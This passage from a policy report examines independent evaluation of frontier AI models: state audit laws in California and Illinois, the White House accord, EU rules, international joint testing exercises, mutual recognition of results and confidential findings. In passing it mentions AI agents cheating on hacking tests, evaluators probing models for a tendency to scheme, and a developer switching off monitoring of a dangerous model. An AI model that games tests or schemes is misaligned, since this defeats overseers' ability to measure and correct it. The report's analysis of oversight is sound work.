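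The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A test of whether a model can help design a virus probably falls outside that definition unless it is part of such a check, so METR and SecureBio might be able to do much of their current work without registering.

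The independence rules go further than the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1. Nobody may negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, so the kind of job talks that AEF-1's checklist failed to reveal would be illegal in a covered audit. Auditors also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility at the company for the matter under audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final law lets them apply as soon as it ends.

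Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company it audited but does not have to publish it or send it to the state. The report must list any serious gaps in the auditor's access, which would stop an auditor from presenting a shallow review as thorough. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond. Unregistered auditors cannot sell covered audits, so removal could seriously damage an auditor's business, but only if other laws create enough demand for such audits.

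### The recommendations of November 2026

California may soon create that demand. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom appointed four experts to advise on stricter rules, including Gillian Hadfield, who had long argued for licensed private regulators. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reported that the options then included a requirement to embed independent third parties in frontier developers to verify their safety frameworks and assess their evaluations.

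The Government Operations Agency published the resulting report on 18 November. It recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more advanced AI. Evaluators could hardly meet the testing requirement with a few days of tests before a release. They would need access to models during training, which comes close to embedding even if they do not work in the company's offices.

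Several of the proposals address evaluators' dependence on developers. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or skill. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies, as the researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. METR's Rif Saurous told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

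The report proposes extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. This could help an evaluator's staff, if the law counted them as contractors, and would give a developer's former employees more confidence to speak to evaluators. A proposal less helpful to evaluation is a surcharge on auditors' fees to help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Public computing could be useful to evaluators, but a surcharge that rises with the cost of an audit gives companies a reason to choose cheaper audits.

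Wiblin noted in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of this was law yet and that the legislature was due to return on 7 December. He considered the prospects good because the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had promised to follow through and his party held more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. Wiblin thought a court challenge was a greater danger to the plan than a federal law overriding it.

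### Illinois and New York

Illinois is the only state that already requires frontier developers to hire outside auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A young company with a very capable model but few customers would therefore be exempt.

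The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* summarises the main terms. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for each later violation. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) adds that the auditor gets access to all necessary materials but must follow the developer's rules on security and confidentiality.

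Auditors have a legal right to the materials they need, which no evaluator had at OpenAI in 2026. If a developer refuses to hand over a document, the auditor no longer has to rely on the company's goodwill or on embarrassing it in public. But the developer still hires the auditor and presumably pays it. The ban on financial interests can prevent an auditor from owning shares in its client, but the auditor will still hope to keep the contract.

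The greater weakness is that the auditor judges the developer against the developer's own safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists subjects that every framework must address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the use of models inside the company, but the developer decides how demanding its promises on each subject are. A company that promised to stop training whenever a model crossed a clear threshold could fail its audit, while a rival that promised only to "consider appropriate measures" would pass. Companies may respond by making their promises vaguer.

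Even so, the audits would fill a gap in current practice. The Illinois audit is designed to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, which Zvi Mowshowitz complained that none of OpenAI's four pilots will do. Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the law as part of a wider move from making companies document their safety procedures to making them show that the procedures work. It compares the requirement with audits under the EU's Digital Services Act.

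Illinois could also require companies to respond to their audits, as the Digital Services Act does. Under the Act, a very large online platform chooses and pays its auditor, as in Illinois, but if the audit is anything less than fully positive, the platform has one month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. If it rejects one, it must give its reasons and say what it will do instead.

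New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require developers to hire an outside auditor. It is otherwise similar to the California and Illinois laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53 and the amended New York law. Since the leading developers operate in all three states, New Yorkers will be able to read the published Illinois audits. Virginia has ordered a study of whether to adopt independent verification organisations too.

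### The White House Accord and Congress

The federal government has asked for less. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the six signatories agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An independent committee of each company's board receives the auditor's reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems they identify. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text.

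This wording covers a company's safeguards but does not call for a separate judgement on how dangerous its models are. The accord also does not define "independent", so a signatory could probably hire a consulting firm that sells the signatory's own products. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. OpenAI could therefore count its November pilots towards its commitment.

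The accord adds no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A court therefore could not use it to order a signatory to hire an auditor. However, the signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

The FRONTIER Act would write testing requirements into federal law. In early October, Jefferson Public Radio reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supported the bill and that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had called for a committee vote. Wiblin wrote after the November elections that Congress did not yet have the votes to pass such rules over a presidential veto. The Great American AI Act, an earlier discussion draft by a Republican and a Democrat, would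 have the federal government license verification organisations. DLA Piper explains that large developers would then hire one of them.

OpenAI's published blueprint for a federal law also includes outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the blueprint simply lists obligations, when many of them, including the audits, can work only after other steps are in place. The Illinois law has a similar problem, since it will require audits before there is agreement on what a good safety framework contains.

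### What the evaluator's report can lead to

| Instrument | Who must have an outside evaluation | Who picks the evaluator | Who sees the full report | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models, with two exceptions | The developer | The developer; the AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows | The developer must take it into account and may not proceed if the risk is unacceptable |
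| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Any general-purpose model the AI Office decides to evaluate | The Commission | The Commission | Orders to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it; fines for breaches |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | The company that wants an audit | The company | No set consequence; a court may consider the audit |
| California, November proposals | Developers of powerful models | Possibly the state | For the legislature to decide | The state could order a shutdown in an emergency |
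| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, from 2028 | The developer | The developer; two state bodies and the public get at least a redacted version | The attorney general can seek penalties if the finding reveals a violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody | No evaluator required | No report required | No audit to act on |
| White House Accord | Six signatories, by promise | The company | A committee of the company's board | The committee ensures that the company fixes the problem |
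| Federal bills | Large frontier developers, under the discussion draft | The developer, from a list of licensed bodies | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |

Only the Commission can both choose the evaluator and order a model off the market based on the evaluator's findings. California's proposals would come closest in the United States. In the other cases, a bad finding goes first to the developer's own managers or directors, and a public authority acts only if the finding also reveals a breach of the law.

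### Public tasks and public duties

Legal recognition gives evaluators protections they have been unable to negotiate themselves. Developers in Illinois will not be able to avoid a difficult auditor by skipping the audit. Registered auditors in California will be able to tell clients that the law requires them to report any gaps in their access. Laws can also protect better evaluators from cheaper rivals by holding every auditor to the same minimum standard. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing models merely to reassure the public.

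Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that when a company commissions an assessment to satisfy a law, it tends to do the minimum, and assessors find it harder to win the support they need for deeper changes. METR found the faults in Anthropic's staff survey partly because Anthropic volunteered extra material. A company that treated the review as a legal formality might have handed over only what the statute required and had its lawyers answer the questions.

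Critics also worry that private firms will take on a public task without the duties of a public body. A regulator has to follow fair procedures and give reasons for its decisions, and freedom-of-information laws usually let citizens request its documents. An IVO in California will have to report on its methods, but the people a model could harm will have no right to see its findings or appeal them.

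Credit ratings show how laws that rely on private evaluations can go wrong. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the bond market, where sellers before the 2008 crash could shop for the rating they wanted. American regulators had made this problem worse by writing the ratings of a few approved agencies into their rules from 1975, so that many investors had to use them whatever their quality. When investors sued, the agencies often argued that their ratings were opinions protected as free speech. In 2010, Congress ordered federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules.

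Under the first published version of California's certification scheme, developers would have bought certificates as much for the legal protection as for the information in them. The enacted laws mostly avoid this problem, because an audit gives a developer no immunity and the state must declare that registering an auditor is not an endorsement. If Congress or the states later offer companies lighter treatment in return for a clean audit, developers will again have a reason to buy audits for legal protection.

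The French company Poly Implant Prothèse fraudulently filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years. TÜV Rheinland, the private German inspection firm that approved the company's quality system under EU law, missed the fraud. It announced its visits in advance and did not test the implants. In 2017, the EU's highest court held that such a firm had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test products or examine a manufacturer's business records, but that it had to act on evidence that a product might break the rules. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages from the firm. EU legislators, however, made unannounced inspections compulsory.

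Current AI laws strengthen evaluators more than they burden them, mainly by giving them access and making it harder for developers to do without them. But most of the duties these laws give evaluators concern their relationship with the company under review. Under AB 1405, an auditor who discovered that a developer had switched off the monitoring of its most dangerous model would have to tell only the developer. Requiring auditors to notify a public authority when a company leaves a serious danger uncorrected would make their work serve the public more directly, but a developer's staff would speak less freely to someone who might have to report them.

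Legislators will also have to decide who can sue a negligent evaluator. If nobody can, victims of a negligent audit will have no remedy against the auditor. But a single claim after a large cyberattack could exceed all the money METR has raised. Unlimited liability would probably leave the work to big accounting and consulting firms, which can afford the insurance but also sell other services to the companies they would audit.

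## Whether an evaluation made in one country counts in another

The auditors that Illinois and California are planning for will serve those two states, and no foreign government has to accept their findings. A developer that sells one model in fifty countries could therefore face fifty sets of tests, though most of those countries have nobody who could run them. Supporters of private evaluators hope for one thorough evaluation that officials in every country can use.

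Before an evaluation made in one country can count in another, evaluators in both countries need common methods, so that a model gets roughly the same result whoever tests it. An accreditation body has to confirm that they apply those methods competently. Governments then have to accept the work of evaluators that other countries have accredited, an arrangement called mutual recognition. Finally, someone needs legal permission to pass confidential findings to a foreign authority, because a developer will often keep the most important evidence about a dangerous model out of the public report.

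### How laboratory results cross borders

A laboratory in Vietnam can measure the lead in a toy's paint, and a shop in Germany can rely on the result. The laboratory follows ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. Under the standard, it must use validated methods, calibrate its instruments, estimate the uncertainty of each result and protect its staff from commercial pressure. An accreditation body sends experts to watch the staff at work and review their records, and then accredits the laboratory only for specific tests, such as measuring lead in paint.

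Accredited laboratories also take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and compares their results. A laboratory whose result is far from the rest has to find out why.

A German shop cannot tell whether Vietnam's accreditation body is strict. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), which was due to become part of a new body in 2026, solved this by having accreditation bodies inspect one another, usually every four years. Those that pass sign a mutual recognition arrangement and treat each other's accreditations as equal to their own. Thirty-six bodies signed the first version in 2000, and members now come from most of the world's trading nations.

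The ILAC arrangement does not bind governments, which can still insist on a local test. Governments' own recognition agreements can take a long time to put into practice. The European Union and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but did not start doing so until 2017, because each side first had to satisfy itself that the other's inspectors were good enough.

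The closest precedent for AI is probably chemical safety testing. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have had to accept one another's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its rules on good laboratory practice. Each country still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. This division between testing and deciding would also suit AI. The rules on laboratory practice grew out of a scandal in the 1970s, when American investigators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a private evaluator that tested chemicals and drugs for their manufacturers, had invented some of its results.

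| What a result needs in order to travel | Laboratory testing | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common methods | Published standards for thousands of tests | International guidance for automated question-and-answer tests |
| Proof of competence | Outside inspections and proficiency tests | Evaluators' own checklists, and joint exercises among public institutes |
| Accreditation | National accreditation bodies | Planned in California and by the three companies behind SAFA |
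| Mutual recognition | ILAC's arrangement, and treaties in some industries | None |
| A route for confidential findings | Agreements between regulators | Mostly contracts with developers |

### The joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of public institutes, has worked mainly on common methods. In its founding mission statement, it said it wanted to support "interoperable principles and best practices", which does not commit members to accept each other's results. It has held three joint testing exercises. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists their dates and places.

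In the first exercise, which the Network presented in San Francisco in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, a tendency to invent answers, and ability in several languages. The second, which followed in Paris in February 2025, examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and tried them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. The institutes also found that an AI model grading the answers did not always agree with human reviewers, and that its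 reliability varied between languages.

The third exercise, in July 2025, examined AI agents. One group of institutes tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and another group of three members, including the EU AI Office, tested their hacking skills. The European Commission reported that small changes in the design of a test could significantly alter the results. This is the main practical obstacle to using another country's evaluation. An official who reads that an agent solved 30 per cent of the hacking tasks needs to know whether a slightly different set-up would have produced 45 per cent.

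These exercises resemble the proficiency tests that chemical laboratories take. A large difference is that nobody knows a model's true hacking ability, whereas the organiser of a proficiency test usually has a good idea of how much lead, for example, is in the sample. If two institutes get different results, the higher one is usually closer to what the model can do, provided that the agent didn't cheat, but a third institute might get a higher result still.

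The exercises also did not address the hardest problem of access. The first two used open-weight models, so the institutes needed no developer's permission and had few secrets to protect. The third included some closed models, but the published accounts do not describe a joint test of an unreleased model, the kind most governments know the least about.

Private evaluators took part through their governments. Australia's contribution to the agent tests drew on three private organisations (Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs), a national research agency and a university, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The paper lists nine of the Network's ten members as participants. The United States, which had helped to lead the first exercise, is not on the participant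 lists for the second or third.

### Points of agreement and the first guidance

In February 2026 the Network published what its members agreed on after their meeting in San Diego. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they begin, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check the quality of their results, state how uncertain they are, and consider different languages and cultures. They should also describe each test separately and write their main findings so that non-specialists can follow them.

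Few evaluators would object to any of this, but members had not settled how much evaluators should disclose about dangerous abilities, which tests should come first when money is short, or how to test a whole AI product as opposed to the model inside it. They also could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be. A fixed template would help a foreign official by making it obvious when an evaluator had left something out.

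The American account of the same agreement is less enthusiastic. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary" and says CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST adds that CAISI will continue to advocate for US interests in the Network. Every government promotes its own interests to some extent, but accreditation bodies in other industries try hard to keep national interests out of their inspections of one another.

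The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first detailed guidance in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. The guidance is meant for third-party evaluators, and the members hope it will make evaluations easier to compare, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network's *Best Practice* deals with automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model grades the answers. It covers how to choose an existing set of questions, get a model to perform at its best, run the test and find mistakes in it.

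Much of the advice is about why two honest evaluators might get different results from the same model. Companies that host a model can run it in a compressed form that weakens it, or limit how much text it can read at once. Answers vary between runs even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Evaluators should therefore record who hosted the model, which version they used, all their settings and whether its safeguards were on. They should also keep complete logs of the questions and answers. An evaluator in another country could use these records to repeat the test, or at least see why the results differed.

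The guidance also advises keeping the questions used to adjust the test separate from those used for the final score. An evaluator who rewords the prompts until a model does well on 100 questions, and then reports its score on those 100, will exaggerate how good it is. The guidance suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for adjustments and the rest for the final test, but it calls this split a rule of thumb and says the number of questions matters more. With a small set, the result is very imprecise. A model that answers 20 of the last 25 questions correctly scores 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 61 to 91.

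Evaluators are supposed to compare their early results with the developer's published scores to check that faulty hosting has not weakened the model. This is sensible, but it means the developer's figures can influence an independent test. If the developer reported a low score on a dangerous skill, an evaluator who got the same score might stop looking for better ways to elicit the skill.

The list of what the guidance leaves out is long:

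- tests of agents
- red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model
- assessments that need specialist knowledge to judge a model's work
- open-world evaluations, a newer kind of test in less controlled conditions
- how to write new tests, and how to interpret the results of any test

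The guidance excludes most of the work that makes private evaluators valuable. METR mainly tests agents, Apollo Research looks for a tendency to scheme, and Irregular's simulated attacks involve agents and safeguards. SecureBio's virology test fits the guidance better because it consists of questions with set answers. But the guidance also excludes interpretation, so two evaluators could follow every instruction, get the same score on that test and still disagree about whether the model makes an epidemic more likely.

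The Network had reasons to start with automated tests. They are cheap, and new evaluators will probably run them first, so common habits can spread fastest there. The members plan to turn to agents next. For now, the document refers readers to other guidance on agents, including a protocol by METR, so a private evaluator's methods are already among the methods that governments recommend to evaluators worldwide. Nobody checks whether evaluators follow the guidance, but an accreditation body could easily turn much of it into requirements.

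### Who may receive the confidential findings

Canada's institute has published the most careful account of what an evaluator should tell whom. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand and trust the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and the Network's institutes, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need every detail of a weakness to fix it.

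If an evaluator finds a reliable way around a model's safeguards, it could send the method securely to the developer or to one of the Network's institutes, and publish only a general description. It should still publish its confidence intervals. The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent. If a foreign evaluator gets 87 per cent, which is within that interval, the two results probably do not conflict.

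The Canadian advice assumes that the evaluator is free to share its findings. A private evaluator has usually signed a confidentiality agreement before seeing the model, and the developer decides who else may receive the details. METR could not simply send Singapore the evidence that Anthropic redacted from its November report. A public institute has more freedom, but its agreements with developers and its country's secrecy laws also limit what it can share.

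Regulators in other fields have dealt with this through agreements with one another. Since 2002, more than a hundred securities regulators have signed a common memorandum that lets them request bank and trading records from each other. The EU's AI Act already allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under an arrangement that protects it. An evaluator's contract could likewise name the authorities it may alert if it finds a serious danger, so that its staff would not have to choose between breaking the contract and keeping quiet.

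The Paris call of 9 November 2026 addresses part of the problem. Its signatories agreed to build a common evaluation framework that uses the Network's work, to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats, and to collect them in a public repository. They will also study a mechanism for international cooperation on warnings and serious incidents, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). A repository would help a ministry that now has to search dozens of websites. But a developer is quite likely to consider a finding sensitive if it would make a ministry refuse the model.

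Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French government's announcement gives no timetable. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists the six states that signed as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Of these, only Canada and France are among the Network's ten members. The British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the meeting but are not on the list, and no EU official attended.

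### Scale AI's plan to test once

The most direct attempt to make a private evaluation count abroad came in February 2025. Scale AI, an American company best known for preparing training data for AI models, announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. The two would design tests together, and Scale would run them. According to Scale AI, developers of any size could "test their models once" and, if they wished, share the results with institutes around the world.

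Scale argued that without such an arrangement, governments would have to build expensive testing facilities that could not keep up with demand. With it, a small developer would deal with one tester, and an institute in Nairobi or Seoul would get results it could not easily produce itself. Scale also hoped to set up similar programmes with other members of the Network.

But the plan met only some of the conditions for a result to count in another country. No foreign institute had promised to accept Scale's results, and a developer whose model did badly could keep the results private. The subjects Scale named were mathematics, reasoning and coding. Performance in these matters to customers but reveals little about whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

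In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's work on advanced AI. OpenAI or Google would be unlikely to send an unreleased model to a company half owned by a competitor. The US institute became CAISI the same month, with new priorities. It is unclear whether either side formally ended the agreement, and neither appears to have announced a case in which a single test by Scale satisfied an institute abroad.

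An accreditation body could have suspended Scale's accreditation when Meta bought its stake, and foreign governments that relied on it would have known at once. Without such a body, each government would have had to notice the sale and work out for itself whether Scale was still independent.

### An Illinois audit in Brussels and Dodoma

Suppose that in 2028 a large developer completes its first audit under the Illinois law. The auditor finds that the developer has kept the promises in its safety framework, with two minor exceptions. The developer sends the report to the EU AI Office and to the government of Tanzania, which is not a member of the Network, and asks both to accept it instead of doing their own evaluations.

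Illinois requires the auditor to check whether the company followed its own framework, while the AI Act requires the company to assess and reduce systemic risks whatever the framework says, so the audit would not answer the AI Office's question. If the framework called for a weak test of biological dangers and the company ran that test properly, it would pass in Illinois and might still fall short in Europe. The audit could also be up to a year old, and the company may have released a stronger model since.

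The Office would then have to decide whether the auditor was good enough. The AI Act allows bodies from other countries to assess certain high-risk products, such as medical devices that contain AI, if the EU has an agreement with that country, but this provision does not cover general-purpose models. The Office's staff would have to check the auditor's skills and finances themselves, and would probably have to repeat this for every new auditor.

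Confidentiality would be less of an obstacle, because the developer could hand over the full report, and if it refused, the Commission could demand the documents it needs. The Office would most likely treat the audit as useful evidence about the company's management and security, but still expect a separate evaluation of the model.

Tanzania would be in a much weaker position. It would probably receive only the public, redacted report, and it has little power to demand more. Its officials would want to know whether the model's safeguards work in Kiswahili, which most Tanzanians speak, and whether the company would warn them about a serious incident. An audit of the company's own framework may well cover neither question.

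Kenya could help with the first question. It belongs to the Network, took part in the 2025 language tests and shares Kiswahili with Tanzania. If its institute tested the same model's safeguards in Kiswahili and gave Tanzania the results, the two countries would mainly need to trust each other, and could do without a treaty or an accreditation body. Neither country could easily find out whether the redacted parts of the Illinois report contained something that mattered in East Africa.

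### The joint statement of September 2026

Many governments have asked for better access to evaluation. On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a statement with 20 other leaders. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
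2. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation".
3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds.

The first signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included four Nordic countries, several other European ones, Australia, Canada, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By October, nearly 30 countries supported the statement, the Finnish foreign ministry told Jefferson Public Radio. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*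 (2026). Neither were Japan or South Korea, so only half of the Network's ten members were original signatories.

The statement is not binding and does not ask governments to accept one another's evaluations, though common standards would make that easier later. The first request could make it harder for a while. If 30 countries each make testing before deployment mandatory, developers will face up to 30 different requirements until someone aligns them.

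*Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the day after the launch, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks it will be very hard to create an international framework for evaluating commercial AI before the United States has its own. His argument is strong because most frontier developers and evaluators are subject to American law.

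Some governments hope to work with individual states instead. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, suggested that medium-sized countries and California could combine their economic weight to persuade the largest companies to follow the statement's guidelines. Jefferson Public Radio also reports that a new AI evaluation group, which it does not name, launched before UN officials in New York that September. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote California's law on independent verification organisations, spoke last and asked countries and developers to set up standards committees, partly so that evaluators can do their work properly. If California licenses auditors, foreign governments that want to work with the state could accept any auditor on its list.

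### What the UN and the OECD could contribute

The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and publish a report every year. The General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to InfoCom's *Ο ΟΗΕ διορίζει σαράντα διεθνείς επιστήμονες για την AI* (2026). The American delegate said the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July, which found that AI's abilities were advancing quickly and listed risks ranging from misinformation to systems that people might struggle to control (summarized in dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*, 2026).

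The panel reviews evidence but does not test models or judge evaluators. It could still make private evaluations more useful abroad by explaining which results experts from many countries consider sound. A ministry in Accra or Hanoi may find that more convincing than an assurance from California. But the panel depends on what evaluators publish, and a yearly report will usually discuss models that developers have already replaced. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the panel's own warning that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act.

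Speakers at the Security Council's discussion of AI on 23 September agreed on much of what AI governance lacks. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). None of these proposals requires a new institution if the companies are willing to start with their own models.

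The OECD runs a more modest scheme. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and since February 2025 the OECD has collected companies' answers to a standard questionnaire about how they follow it. About twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The questions cover how a company identifies risks and whether outsiders test its models. The OECD publishes the answers without checking them, so readers can compare only what companies claim to do.

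The questionnaire could be more useful if companies had to attach their outside evaluations and list any redactions. The OECD also has more than forty years of experience getting governments to accept each other's chemical tests. Agreement is easier there than at the UN because the OECD is smaller and its members have more in common, but China and most poorer countries do not belong to it. A few non-members, including India and South Africa, have joined the chemicals system anyway, so being outside the OECD need not be a permanent barrier.

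Philippe Metzger heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, one of the two bodies that publish ISO/IEC 17025. He told Stokel-Walker that in a more fragmented world "it's much more difficult to reach consensus" on technical standards.

### Evaluators in two countries

Most of the private evaluators that frontier developers give access to their models are American or British. METR, SecureBio, Transluce and Goodfire are American, while Apollo Research and Faculty have their headquarters in London. The main exception is Irregular, in Israel. The two public institutes with the most access to unreleased models are also American and British. When a government elsewhere reads an "independent" evaluation of an American model, the evaluator is therefore usually from the United States or one of its closest allies.

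This does not necessarily make the findings wrong. METR has criticised American developers more effectively than any foreign government has. But an evaluator can be independent of the companies it evaluates without being independent of its government. An American court could order METR to hand over its records, and the government could use secrecy or export rules to stop an American evaluator from telling foreigners about a weakness that US agencies wanted to exploit. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a foreign defence ministry would still have to consider the possibility, especially when the US government says openly that it uses the Network to advance American interests.

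Where evaluators work also affects what they look for. A team in Berkeley will tend to write its tests in English and think first of threats to American power grids and laboratories. It may not notice that a model gives dangerous medical advice in Telugu, or that a fraud safeguard fails with the mobile payment systems many Africans use.

Governments outside the leading AI countries also worry about being shut out. *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that in the consultations before the UN's first global dialogue on AI in July 2026, governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most others chose safety. At the General Assembly in September, Pakistan supported slowing down frontier AI but warned that this must not become "a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About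 AI at the UN*). Mutual recognition could raise the same fear, because if only American and British evaluators can meet the standard, a developer in Lagos or Karachi might have to pay one of them before selling its model abroad.

European law on credit ratings suggests one way for evaluators in different countries to share responsibility. The leading rating agencies are American, and European governments resented their influence during the financial crisis. Since 2009, EU rules have let banks use a rating from outside Europe for regulatory purposes if an agency registered in the EU endorses it and takes responsibility for its quality. A separate route covers agencies from countries whose rules the EU considers equivalent. An evaluator in Singapore or Nairobi could similarly endorse one of METR's reports after seeing the evidence and repeating some of the tests. The developer would have to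 allow this, but giving one more evaluator access under the same confidentiality rules would add little to the risk of a leak.

Local evaluators would first need practice, much of which they can get without anyone's permission. The British and Singaporean governments offer their testing software, Inspect and Moonshot, for free, and open-weight models are available to everyone. At the Paris meeting, the British prime minister offered other countries his institute's expertise. Japan's prime minister pointed to her country's institute, though she added that states may choose different ways of supervising models. Evaluators could learn a good deal by sending staff to either institute. If a Kenyan team repeated a sample of METR's tests on a published model and got similar results, Kenyan officials would have a reason to trust METR's methods regardless of where METR is based.

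## What private bodies can do between China and Western countries

A successful repeat of METR's tests might persuade Kenyan officials, but Chinese officials have stronger reasons to distrust an American evaluator. China has its own frontier developers, competes with the United States for chips and military advantage, and does not belong to the Network. Non-governmental bodies have tried to work around this distrust by bringing scientists together, writing standards that resemble Western ones, and testing Chinese models with published parameters.

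### Meetings between scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are private meetings of senior scientists and governance experts from China and Western countries, who attend as individuals. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, organises them. Regular participants include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Between October 2023 and July 2025 the group met near Oxford, in Beijing, in Venice and in Shanghai, and issued a statement each time.

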